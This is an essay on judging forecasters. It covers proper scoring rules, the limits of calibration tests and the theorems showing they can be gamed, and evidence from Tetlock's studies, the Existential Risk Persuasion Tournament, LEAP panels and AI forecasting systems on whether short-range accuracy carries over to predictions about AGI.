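If a forecaster has credence p in an event and states probability q, she expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where lower is better. She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she states exactly what she believes. If her credence is 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 50%, and 0.30 from saying 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating her true credence.

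If the rule averaged the plain gaps instead of squaring them, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate. The logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, is also proper and punishes confident mistakes more severely. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general split into calibration and discrimination, so the difference between A and B is not specific to Brier's formula.

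A proper score encourages sincere forecasts only from people who care about their average score. If only the winner of a contest gets a prize, or bold forecasts get the most attention, exaggerating may still be the better strategy. A sincere forecast also doesn't show that the forecaster has knowledge. Someone who holds a credence of 0.7 for bad reasons still expects the best score from saying 70%, and those bad reasons can lower the score only through the outcomes of many questions.

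### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a forecaster keeps saying 10% about events of a kind that really happen 20% of the time. How many settled questions would reveal this? The answer depends on which errors the tester will tolerate. A common choice is a 5% risk of condemning a forecaster who is right and a 20% risk of clearing one who is wrong. The standard approximation then gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69

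where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two risks. With about 70 questions, the tester would expect 7 events if the forecaster is right and 14 if the true rate is 20%, and a cut-off at about 11 separates the two cases fairly well. With 20 questions the expected numbers are 2 and 4, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see four or more events about 13% of the time.

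Small probabilities take far more data to check. A tester who suspects in advance that the forecasts are too low needs about 800 questions to tell a stated 1% from a true 2%, and about 8,000 to tell 0.1% from 0.2%, if the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real error. At the same error rates, a tester who wants to detect errors in either direction needs about 980 questions to tell 1% from 2%, compared with about 86 to tell 10% from 20%. No record could show that a researcher who puts the risk of extinction through AI at 1% should have said 2%.

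The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI often aren't. Five of the milestones in AI Impacts' 2022 survey were reached together when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If every pair among 70 questions has a correlation of just 0.1, the overall frequency is about as informative as one from 9 independent questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would supply some of the settled questions the field lacks. But if a hundred milestones all depended on the same trend, they would test the forecasters' view of that trend about once.

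Suppose the data consist of a single event, which one forecaster gave a 10% chance and another gave 50%. If it happens, then by Bayes' theorem the evidence favours the second forecaster by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5 to 1. A reader who started out trusting the first forecaster ten times as much should still favour them by 2 to 1. If the event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. The hundred questions that A and B answered provide much stronger evidence. Although most of the individual answers were weak evidence, multiplying the ratios together gives odds of about 26,000 to 1 in favour of B's probabilities over A's.

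### Can forecasters vouch for themselves?

When there are too few outcomes to check, a forecaster may instead assure people that she knows how reliable her judgments are. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid proved a theorem that makes such assurances almost worthless. The theorem applies to coherent forecasters, whose credences obey the laws of probability. No set of bets that a coherent forecaster regards as fair is certain to lose her money.

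Dawid imagines a coherent forecaster who predicts rain each day after seeing what happened the day before. Whenever she says 30%, she believes, given everything she knows at the time, that rain has a 30% chance. She must therefore be certain that her errors on those days will balance out in the long run, and that it will rain on 30% of them. She must be equally certain that her average forecast will match the frequency of rain on any other infinite selection of days, provided the days are chosen without looking at the weather being forecast.

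Dawid found this result disturbing. Suppose the forecaster states a temperature each day that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and over many days the maximum is above it 80% of the time. Most people would tell her to raise her forecasts. But she had already taken the earlier surprises into account when she made each new forecast, so if she is coherent she must attribute the whole run to bad luck. If she adjusts her numbers to fit her record, she admits that she did not really believe them. Dawid thought she should adjust them anyway. He thought forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat a computer system's, and revise or replace them when they stop fitting the facts, even if they have to give up coherence.

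A coherent set of credences that stayed calibrated whatever happened would solve this problem. Dawid doubted that one existed, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none does. For any coherent forecaster, Oakes describes a world in which the real chance of rain always differs from her forecast. For example, when she says 30%, the real chance is 80%. She will be badly miscalibrated in that world but certain that she is well calibrated.

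Coherence is also a weak requirement. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's article, points out that a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Other people therefore can't judge whether a forecaster is well calibrated from her own confidence that she is, since a foolish forecaster who is coherent is just as confident as an expert.

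Dawid's theorem assumes that the forecaster sees each result before making the next forecast. Someone who today makes twenty forecasts about 2040 gets no such feedback. If all twenty depend on one guess about the speed of AI progress, they may all be wrong together, so she can coherently doubt her own calibration on these long-range questions.

### How to pass without knowing anything

Some tests are easy to pass by trickery. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give the example of a test that compares a forecaster's average probability of rain with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster who knows nothing about weather can say 50% on the first day. After that, she says 100% if her forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% if they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days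 her average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency, even though many of the individual forecasts were absurd.

Proper calibration tests are stricter, because they check each stated probability separately. Oakes's construction defeats any forecaster whose next forecast follows predictably from the past. But in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can escape by randomising, for example by rolling a die to decide between saying 30% and saying 60%. The proof that Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, later gave treats forecasting as a game:

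1. The forecaster plays against an imaginary opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather. The forecaster must state a whole percentage each day and wants a small calibration error. Nature wants a large one. Both may randomise.
2. Suppose that Nature has to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any dice it will roll. The forecaster can then work out the real chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest percentage point. Over a long period her calibration error will be tiny.
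3. She can do this whatever strategy Nature announces.
4. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the order of moves doesn't matter as long as both players can randomise. Anything the forecaster can secure by replying to Nature's strategy, she can also secure by committing herself first.
5. So there is a randomised strategy that will almost certainly make her well calibrated whatever the weather does, even if she knows nothing about it.

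The strategy fails if Nature can see the result of the die before choosing the day's weather. This hardly matters for rain, but it can matter when people control the event. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes an agent who waits for the published forecast and then makes the event happen only if the forecast was below 50%. No forecaster can be calibrated against such an agent. Investors and governments also read forecasts of AGI before they act, but they are presumably not trying to make the forecasts wrong.

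Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that designing a better test helps little. The second step of the argument relies only on the fact that a forecaster who states the true probabilities will pass the calibration test, and this is true of any sensible test. So for any test that is unlikely to fail a forecaster who knows the truth, there is a randomised strategy that makes an ignorant forecaster just as likely to pass, whatever happens.

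Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to cases where the tester can collect data for as long as she likes. Their result requires that the test be unlikely to reject the true probabilities, whatever these are, and that it judge the forecaster only on the forecasts made so far and their outcomes. Calibration tests meet both conditions, and so do tests that compare the likelihood of the data under the forecasts with its likelihood under a fixed alternative. If a real expert passes such a test with a probability of 95%, someone who knows nothing can pass with a probability as close to 95% as they like. Shmaya showed that even an infinite record would not help a tester who has only the forecasts and the outcomes.

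Contracts don't solve the problem either. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays an expert in advance and punishes them if the test later rejects their forecasts. If the terms are good enough for every real expert to accept, an ignorant person will accept them too, even if they judge the offer by its worst case. Heavier punishments don't change this, because real experts would then require higher pay to accept.

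The theorems show that passing a test any expert would pass doesn't prove that someone is an expert, even with unlimited data. A forecaster can even achieve perfect calibration without cheating, as Forecaster A does by repeating a known base rate. The theorems give no reason to suspect AI forecasters of fraud. As far as anyone knows, these forecasters don't calculate minimax strategies, which require a long series of questions with an answer after each one. Long-range forecasters don't have such a series.

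A good Brier score is in one way harder to fake than good calibration, because the randomised strategy produces calibration but no discrimination. Foster and Hart point out that a real expert who used this strategy would have to ignore whatever they knew. But the tester needs to know what counts as a good Brier score. Foster and Vohra explain that the best possible score depends on how unpredictable the events really are, and a tester who knew that would already have some of the expert's knowledge. Proper scores are therefore good for ranking forecasters but can't certify one forecaster alone.

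### Tests that work

The impossibility results have assumptions, and each assumption suggests a way around them.

To pass reliably, an ignorant forecaster has to know the test, or at least the odds that the tester will choose each possible test. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy gives a reliable chance of passing every test of the kind they consider. So a forecaster who made predictions before anyone decided how to score them deserves more credit than one who knew the scoring method beforehand.

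The forecaster also reveals only one forecast at a time. If she must state at the start a probability for every possible turn of events, the tester can use predictions whose conditions have not yet arisen, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after." *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that real experts will probably pass and that no strategy guarantees an ignorant forecaster will pass. For AGI, this favours forecasters who say in advance what they would predict under various conditions over those who announce a new date every few months. But few people could give a probability for every possible turn of events.

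Other solutions relax the demand that the test pass every possible expert, and let the tester rule out some theories of the world in advance. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, consider experts whose theories are structured so that people can learn from data. Each expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. A test based on that prediction passes the informed expert and fails the uninformed one. Stewart shows that testing generally works if the tester has prior beliefs about how the world might be and accepts a small risk, as judged by those beliefs, of failing a real expert. Both solutions require the tester to know something about the subject already. People who disagree about AGI disagree about these background assumptions, so they would probably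 disagree about which test to use.

Limited computing power also constrains an ignorant forecaster. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test, devised by Vohra and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, that an uninformed person could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which most experts think ordinary computers can't do.

The most practical reply is to test forecasters against each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that the impossibility result reverses if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. Suppose each day's chance of rain is either 90% or 10%, decided by a fair coin toss. An ignorant forecaster who says 50% every day cannot be faulted when tested alone, because rain falls on half the days in no pattern visible in the record. But a rival who knows how the coin landed will say 90% or 10%. If the more probable weather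 occurs on nine of the first ten days, the evidence already favours the rival by about 40 to 1. The method fails only if the two give nearly the same forecasts, in which case the choice between them hardly matters.

A related method, which Foster and Vohra credit to Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, checks whether each forecaster remains calibrated when the tester takes the other's forecasts into account. On the fifty questions where B said 10%, A said 30% and only 10% came true. On the fifty where B said 50%, A again said 30% and half came true. A is perfectly calibrated over all the questions together, but only B is calibrated within each group.

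This is encouraging for anyone choosing between forecasters with long records on the same questions, but the guarantee depends on one of them knowing the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra report Olszewski and Sandroni's finding that if none of the forecasters knows the true probabilities, all of them can still produce false forecasts that pass the test. It is quite possible that nobody knows the true probabilities for AGI. A comparison could still be useful for showing that one group predicts better than another, but the better group might still be poorly informed.

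### What calibration adds to a claim about one event

Some philosophers and statisticians think that calibration has no bearing on a single event. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequency is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a feature of a person's whole body of opinion. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, make a similar argument from statistics, that finite data can reveal averages over groups of events but never the probability of an individual event. If two models often disagree by a wide margin, the cases on which they disagree will show that at least one of them is wrong, but a disagreement about one event provides no such group of cases.

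A and B were both perfectly calibrated, but they gave different probabilities on all hundred questions. So even if the LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project both had perfect calibration on thousands of earlier questions, they could keep their present forecasts of advanced AI, and a reader could not choose between those forecasts on calibration alone.

Calibration is still relevant, because it helps a listener interpret a number. When a person with no record says there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2035, the listener doesn't know whether events that this person calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time or 40%. Stated probabilities can be far from the actual frequencies, and nobody should take them at face value from forecasters with such a record. Foster and Vohra quote Tetlock's finding that optimists gave a 65% probability to favourable ten-year outcomes that happened only 15% of the time, while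 pessimists gave 70% to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

Poor calibration over many independent questions is therefore a good reason to distrust a forecaster's numbers, though not necessarily their ability to sort cases by likelihood, as C shows. Good calibration is a weaker reason for trust, because the forecaster may have real insight or may just have known the base rates and stayed close to them. On ordinary questions a listener often does not need to know which, since a forecaster who says 30% about a kind of event that happens 30% of the time is giving sound advice. The difference matters for an unprecedented transition, because there is no agreed base rate and a forecaster who relied on base rates can no longer do so. Someone like B, who can see why one case is more likely than another, may still have something to offer, so discrimination is the more relevant part of the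 record.

Even B's record supports a forecast of AGI only with a further assumption. A listener who adopts B's 50% because half of B's earlier 50% forecasts came true is placing AGI in the reference class of "things B calls 50% likely". That is reasonable if B judges AGI by the same methods, and with the same sort of evidence, as the earlier questions. The earlier score can't show whether B does. If those questions were about elections and inflation over the next twelve months, B may be well calibrated on them and still be unable to tell whether AGI is 50% likely.

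## Whether skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones

News reports and policy papers on AGI often quote superforecasters alongside AI researchers, although superforecasters have no record of predicting AGI either. The case for listening to them rests on other questions:

1. These people have been accurate on questions whose answers are known.
2. Accuracy in forecasting is a general skill.
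3. So these people are credible on a question whose answer is not yet known.

Premise 1 is true of superforecasters almost by definition. Premise 2 is harder to assess because a question about AGI differs from the usual tournament question in several ways. The horizon may be decades instead of months, the subject is technology instead of politics, and there is no agreed precedent. Forecasting skill might carry over despite one of these differences but not another.

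Part of the skill clearly can't carry over to long-range questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, describes discussion and updating as essential to the superforecasters' method. A forecaster who reads the news every day and revises each estimate will do well on whether a government survives the year. But someone who has to act now on a forecast for 2050 gets no benefit from the revisions the forecaster will make in 2049. Some ways of reasoning might carry over, such as starting from base rates and distinguishing a 60% chance from a 70% one.

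### Political experts outside their own subjects

Philip Tetlock became interested in forecasting in 1984, when American experts were arguing about the future of the Soviet Union. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that neither liberals nor conservatives foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but both could explain them afterwards. He began asking specialists for probabilities he could later check. The resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), covers 284 specialists and roughly 80,000 forecasts, mostly about the next one to five years.

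The experts were overconfident. Things they were 85% sure of happened about 65–70% of the time. Kahneman had told Tetlock in 1988 that the average expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, and Tetlock considers that a fair summary of the data.

Specialists in the study made forecasts both inside and outside their own fields, and they did little better inside them. According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, they also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But the study did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though people often say it did.

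This gives premise 2 some support. If an expert on one region forecasts another almost as well as the local specialists do, the skill can't depend much on local knowledge. But the gap between them would also be small if the local specialists knew little that helped them forecast. And every question was about politics or economics, so the study can't show how far the skill extends to other subjects.

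### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 Tetlock helped run the Good Judgment Project, one of several research teams in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. The team assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to work in groups, and gave some of them training in probability. The volunteers answered a deliberately mixed set of questions, including whether Greece would leave the eurozone, what would happen in the Syrian civil war, and how far Spanish bond yields would move.

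Tetlock attributes better accuracy to choosing the right people, training them, helping them work together, and combining their answers well. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from training at 8–12% and from selecting superforecasters at 25–40%. The best forecasters were good at spotting patterns in unfamiliar puzzles and treated their own beliefs as hypotheses to test. Neither trait is specific to politics, and people with these traits did well on widely varied questions, which is probably the best evidence for premise 2.

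Some of the project's success was due to its statisticians, however. When people with different information all said 70%, the team's algorithm might report about 85%, because each person had only part of the evidence. Tetlock explains that the right size for this adjustment can't be deduced and has to be estimated from many forecasts on many topics. There are no AGI outcomes from which to estimate it.

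The project also provides little evidence about long-range forecasting. Its longest questions covered the next 18 to 24 months, and most covered a year or less.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock got some evidence about longer periods from a small side project. In 1988 and 1997 he asked a few dozen people for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he could score them all.

Tetlock and colleagues avoided questions that were too hard, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. They asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would move, because these things change slowly and for reasons that experts partly understand. They compare the task to that of a structural engineer, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can say how quickly the risk grows with the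 steepness of the slope and the type of soil. To qualify, a variable had to change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group judged the nuclear future of 21 countries or other actors, and the 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes. They spent about a minute on each country. The table averages the results over all three horizons. "Others" were well-educated people without special knowledge of that topic.

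| Questions | Forecasters | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | Experts | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| Nuclear status | Others | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Borders | Experts | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.097 |
| Borders | Others | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.092 |

The nuclear experts were much better than the others at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They also beat a formula that was given the true base rates in advance. The experts on borders had no advantage, and errors about borders grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

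Expert forecasts can remain useful over decades, at least on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that subjects differ in this way because of their underlying science, since the engineering needed for a bomb is much better defined than the conditions that break up a country. If that is right, long-range forecasts of AGI should be good only to the extent that people know what building it requires. The disagreement among AI researchers suggests that they don't know this very well.

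The study supports premise 2 less than it first seems to. It compared people by profession, not by their past accuracy. Its three horizons also overlap. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and a forecaster who predicted this in 1997 got credit for it at 5, 10 and 25 years. North Korea's first test came in 2006. Nothing else on the 1997 nuclear list changed, so the 10-year questions already covered every event in the 25-year questions. For the remaining 15 years, the forecasters in that group only had to avoid predicting changes that never came. Tetlock and colleagues say that they asked easy questions about a placid period of history.

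In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely somebody was to use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. The nuclear experts gave an 11% chance over 25 years and the others 18%. No such attack occurred, so the experts have the better score. But over 100 years, the experts said 40% and the others 42%. Trusting the group with the better record therefore tells a reader almost nothing, because the two groups' forecasts for the period still open are nearly the same. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had the worse record.

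The skill of calculating how risk accumulates over time does seem to apply at any horizon. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year and each year is independent, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Many people's estimates rise too slowly as the period gets longer. The nuclear experts' estimates came closest to the formula. But the formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is unlikely for a technology that companies are spending heavily to build.

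### A tournament on existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare short-range accuracy directly with long-range views. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. From June to October they answered 172 questions with horizons from a couple of years to the end of the century. They had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another, but four months of discussion produced little agreement.

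By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the AI progress that occurred. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and comprehension of long texts, respectively.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
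| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both experts and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes all reflect the same improvement in AI models, so it is safer to treat them as roughly one piece of evidence, favouring the experts' view of AI by perhaps 3 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1.

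Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better result on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about new technology.

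Superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists over all 38 questions. This gives premise 2 some support, because the questions were on the specialists' own subjects and the forecasts covered about three years instead of one. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

But on questions about the next three years, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two formulas that require no skill, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and such formulas do well on both. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the extended trend either.

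### What the missing correlation shows

The institute then compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks facing humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

A lack of correlation between short-range skill and estimates for 2100 doesn't show that the skill fails to carry over, because nobody knows yet which estimates are accurate. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%, the skilled forecasters all say between 4% and 6%, and half of the less skilled forecasters say 1% while the other half say 9%. Skill carries over in this example, but its correlation with the estimates is zero because the less skilled forecasters err equally in both directions.

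The measure of skill was also imprecise. Luck plays a large part in a score based on 38 questions, and all the participants were either experts or proven forecasters, so they may not have differed much in skill. Both facts make a real relationship harder to detect. If, to use an invented figure, only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 people, the test would miss a correlation of that size about half the time, so the data are compatible with a modest link.

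The result undermines one common use of the transfer argument, which is to infer that the long-run danger from AI is small because the better forecasters think so. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists in this tournament were more pessimistic about that danger than the superforecasters. But the most accurate participants were no less worried than the least accurate, so the record gives no reason to prefer either view.

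Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. If optimists and pessimists expect much the same of the next three years, we can't use the events of those years to tell which of them is right about 2100. Short-range questions on which the two sides disagree now are more useful. The tournament has at least one such question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

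### Later forecasts of AI

The institute's LEAP panel has made new forecasts about AI every month since 2025, so researchers can check whether forecasters who had been too cautious about AI learned from the experience.

At first the forecasters apparently did not learn enough. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the problems on a difficult programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although it did so by solving only five of 15 problems. In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters'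 was 3.5. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Superforecasters changed their minds more than the experts did. The panel twice rated the expected impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards count as a 7, electricity as an 8 and agriculture as a 9. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. By then superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts did. Willingness to update is part of what makes superforecasters good, but it also means that anyone who relied on their long-range view in 2025 was using a forecast they would soon revise.

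In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts and found that company leaders had been closest to the truth, while superforecasters and the public had been furthest from it. The errors extended beyond tests of ability to revenue and workplace use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they were already earning $100 billion a year by July. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, was among the more accurate forecasts, although many readers had thought it extreme. Events moved at 70–90% of the speed it described.

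Todd's own forecasts on the panel were bolder than most but still underestimated the pace of progress, which Todd attributes to two mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one instead of betting that the new pace would last. Todd also misread test scores. On many tests a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be much closer to a high score than it looks. Todd reports doing better after correcting both mistakes, which suggests that some of the skill needed to forecast AI is specific to AI.

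The ranking of groups is less certain than the finding that most people were too cautious, because company leaders made public statements, often loosely worded, while panel members gave numerical answers to fixed questions. A fair comparison would require all of them to answer the same questions.

Astral Codex Ten reports a reasonable defense of superforecasters. Even good forecasters are sometimes surprised, and since all AI abilities improve together, the misses may amount to one large piece of bad luck. This defense works well for forecasts made at the same time, like those for the four outcomes of the 2022 tournament. It works less well for successive forecasts, because forecasters who learn from each miss should be equally likely to err in either direction the next time. Four successive rounds were all too cautious: the 2022 tournament, the two LEAP forecasts, and a forecast from summer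 2026 in which top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If each direction were equally likely, four errors in the same direction would occur one time in eight. That is suspicious but far from conclusive, especially since people are more likely to write about forecasts that missed.

If superforecasters are wrong about AI, their method may be the reason. They usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly for the details of the case. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that this works less well for AI than reasoning from one big idea, such as scaling laws, even though reasoning from one big idea usually fails. If so, the habits that win forecasting tournaments would be a handicap on the very question for which people want to rely on the winners' authority. But nobody has shown how to recognise in advance the rare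 subject on which a big idea will work.

### The record of past futurists

People have long made predictions about technology, and their record might show how well long-range forecasts usually do. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for such evidence for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and found little of value. Most old forecasts were too vague to judge, and few stated a degree of confidence. Even when a forecast was precise, it could be hard to find out what had happened. Most of the arguments he had seen about whether long-range forecasting is possible just listed a few famous successes or failures.

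Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was more positive in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022). He drew on a study by the consultancy Arb Research, which had collected and scored old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He concluded that such predictions were right often enough to be worth taking seriously.

The software engineer Dan Luu disagreed in *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy* (2022). Luu took well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, from a Wikipedia list and found that they all had poor records. Luu also thought that the scoring behind Karnofsky's conclusion was much too generous.

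Much of this dispute is about how to grade vague predictions. If a writer in 1960 said that people would one day carry telephones everywhere, a generous judge would give full credit, while a strict judge would ask about the date and the details. No one can calculate a Brier score for predictions without stated probabilities. It is also unclear what would count as a "fine" record, because a writer who predicts only obvious things can be right most of the time.

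Luu's explanation of the failures may be more useful than the scores. The futurists who did badly tended to apply one big idea, such as the steady improvement of computer chips, to subjects they knew only superficially. Those who did well knew their subject thoroughly and studied their own mistakes. But Luu chose the successful predictors from memory after the first set had all failed, so the comparison may exaggerate the value of their methods. The comparison is still a reason to be cautious about the big ideas that have recently worked for AI, since earlier futurists were just as sure of theirs.

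### When the forecaster is an AI system

People can now cite past accuracy in support of AI systems' forecasts, as they do for those of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's standing test, uses questions from prediction markets and questions generated from data such as share prices.

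Good Judgment objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that avoids relying on old scores by using new human forecasts each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by 20 points. So the best systems are at least very close to the best people on short-range questions.

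If accuracy were a fully general skill, these systems would deserve as much authority about AGI as superforecasters do, a conclusion few people seem to accept. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. They said 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably beyond their competence. He admits that this looks bad, because he rejected their advice the first time it challenged his own views. His doubt may still be justified, but it applies equally to human superforecasters, whose track records cover the same kinds of question.

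He also asked them whether the number of colds in America would halve by 2040. One system gave a probability of 7%, the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster between 5% and 10%. The close agreement shows that all three reason in similar ways, but it isn't evidence that any of them is accurate about 2040, because the same method could lead them all to the same mistake.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with one of the companies that build AI forecasting systems, used to think that AI lacked the judgment to compete. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that judgment matters less than he had believed. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour and support almost every step of a forecast with historical base rates. If research and base rates are enough to match the best humans on short-range questions, a high score on those questions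 is weak evidence that a forecaster can reason well where base rates are missing.

A model may sometimes earn a good score just by copying other forecasters. Good Judgment points out that when the institute showed an earlier model, GPT-4.5, the current prices on prediction markets, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying a crowd works as long as the crowd is well informed, but it is unclear whether the crowd is well informed about AGI.

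AI systems, like people, have underestimated AI progress. They have no careers to protect or embarrassment to avoid, so those motives can't fully explain the error. But they learned from human writing and use much the same methods, so they are not an independent check on human forecasts.

AI systems may eventually allow a much better test of premise 2. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment that researchers would like to run, in which an AI system with no knowledge of recent events is asked to forecast them. A system that knew nothing after 1990 could answer thousands of questions about 2015, and researchers could score the answers the same day. They could then check whether the systems that do best one year ahead also do best 25 years ahead, and whether the advantage holds for something as new as the smartphone. The answers would all come from a single course of history, so they would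 be far from independent, and a system might pass the test by methods that people don't use. Even so, the experiment would provide much more evidence about long-range skill than the few dozen hurried forecasts from 1988 and 1997.

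## What one forecaster's successes and revisions show

One person's track record is tiny compared with the thousands of answers such an experiment could supply, but it often persuades people more. The best-known example in AI is Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI development from 2022 to 2026. When he and his colleagues released the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Alexander, one of its co-authors, cited the earlier story as a credential. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing some exceptions.

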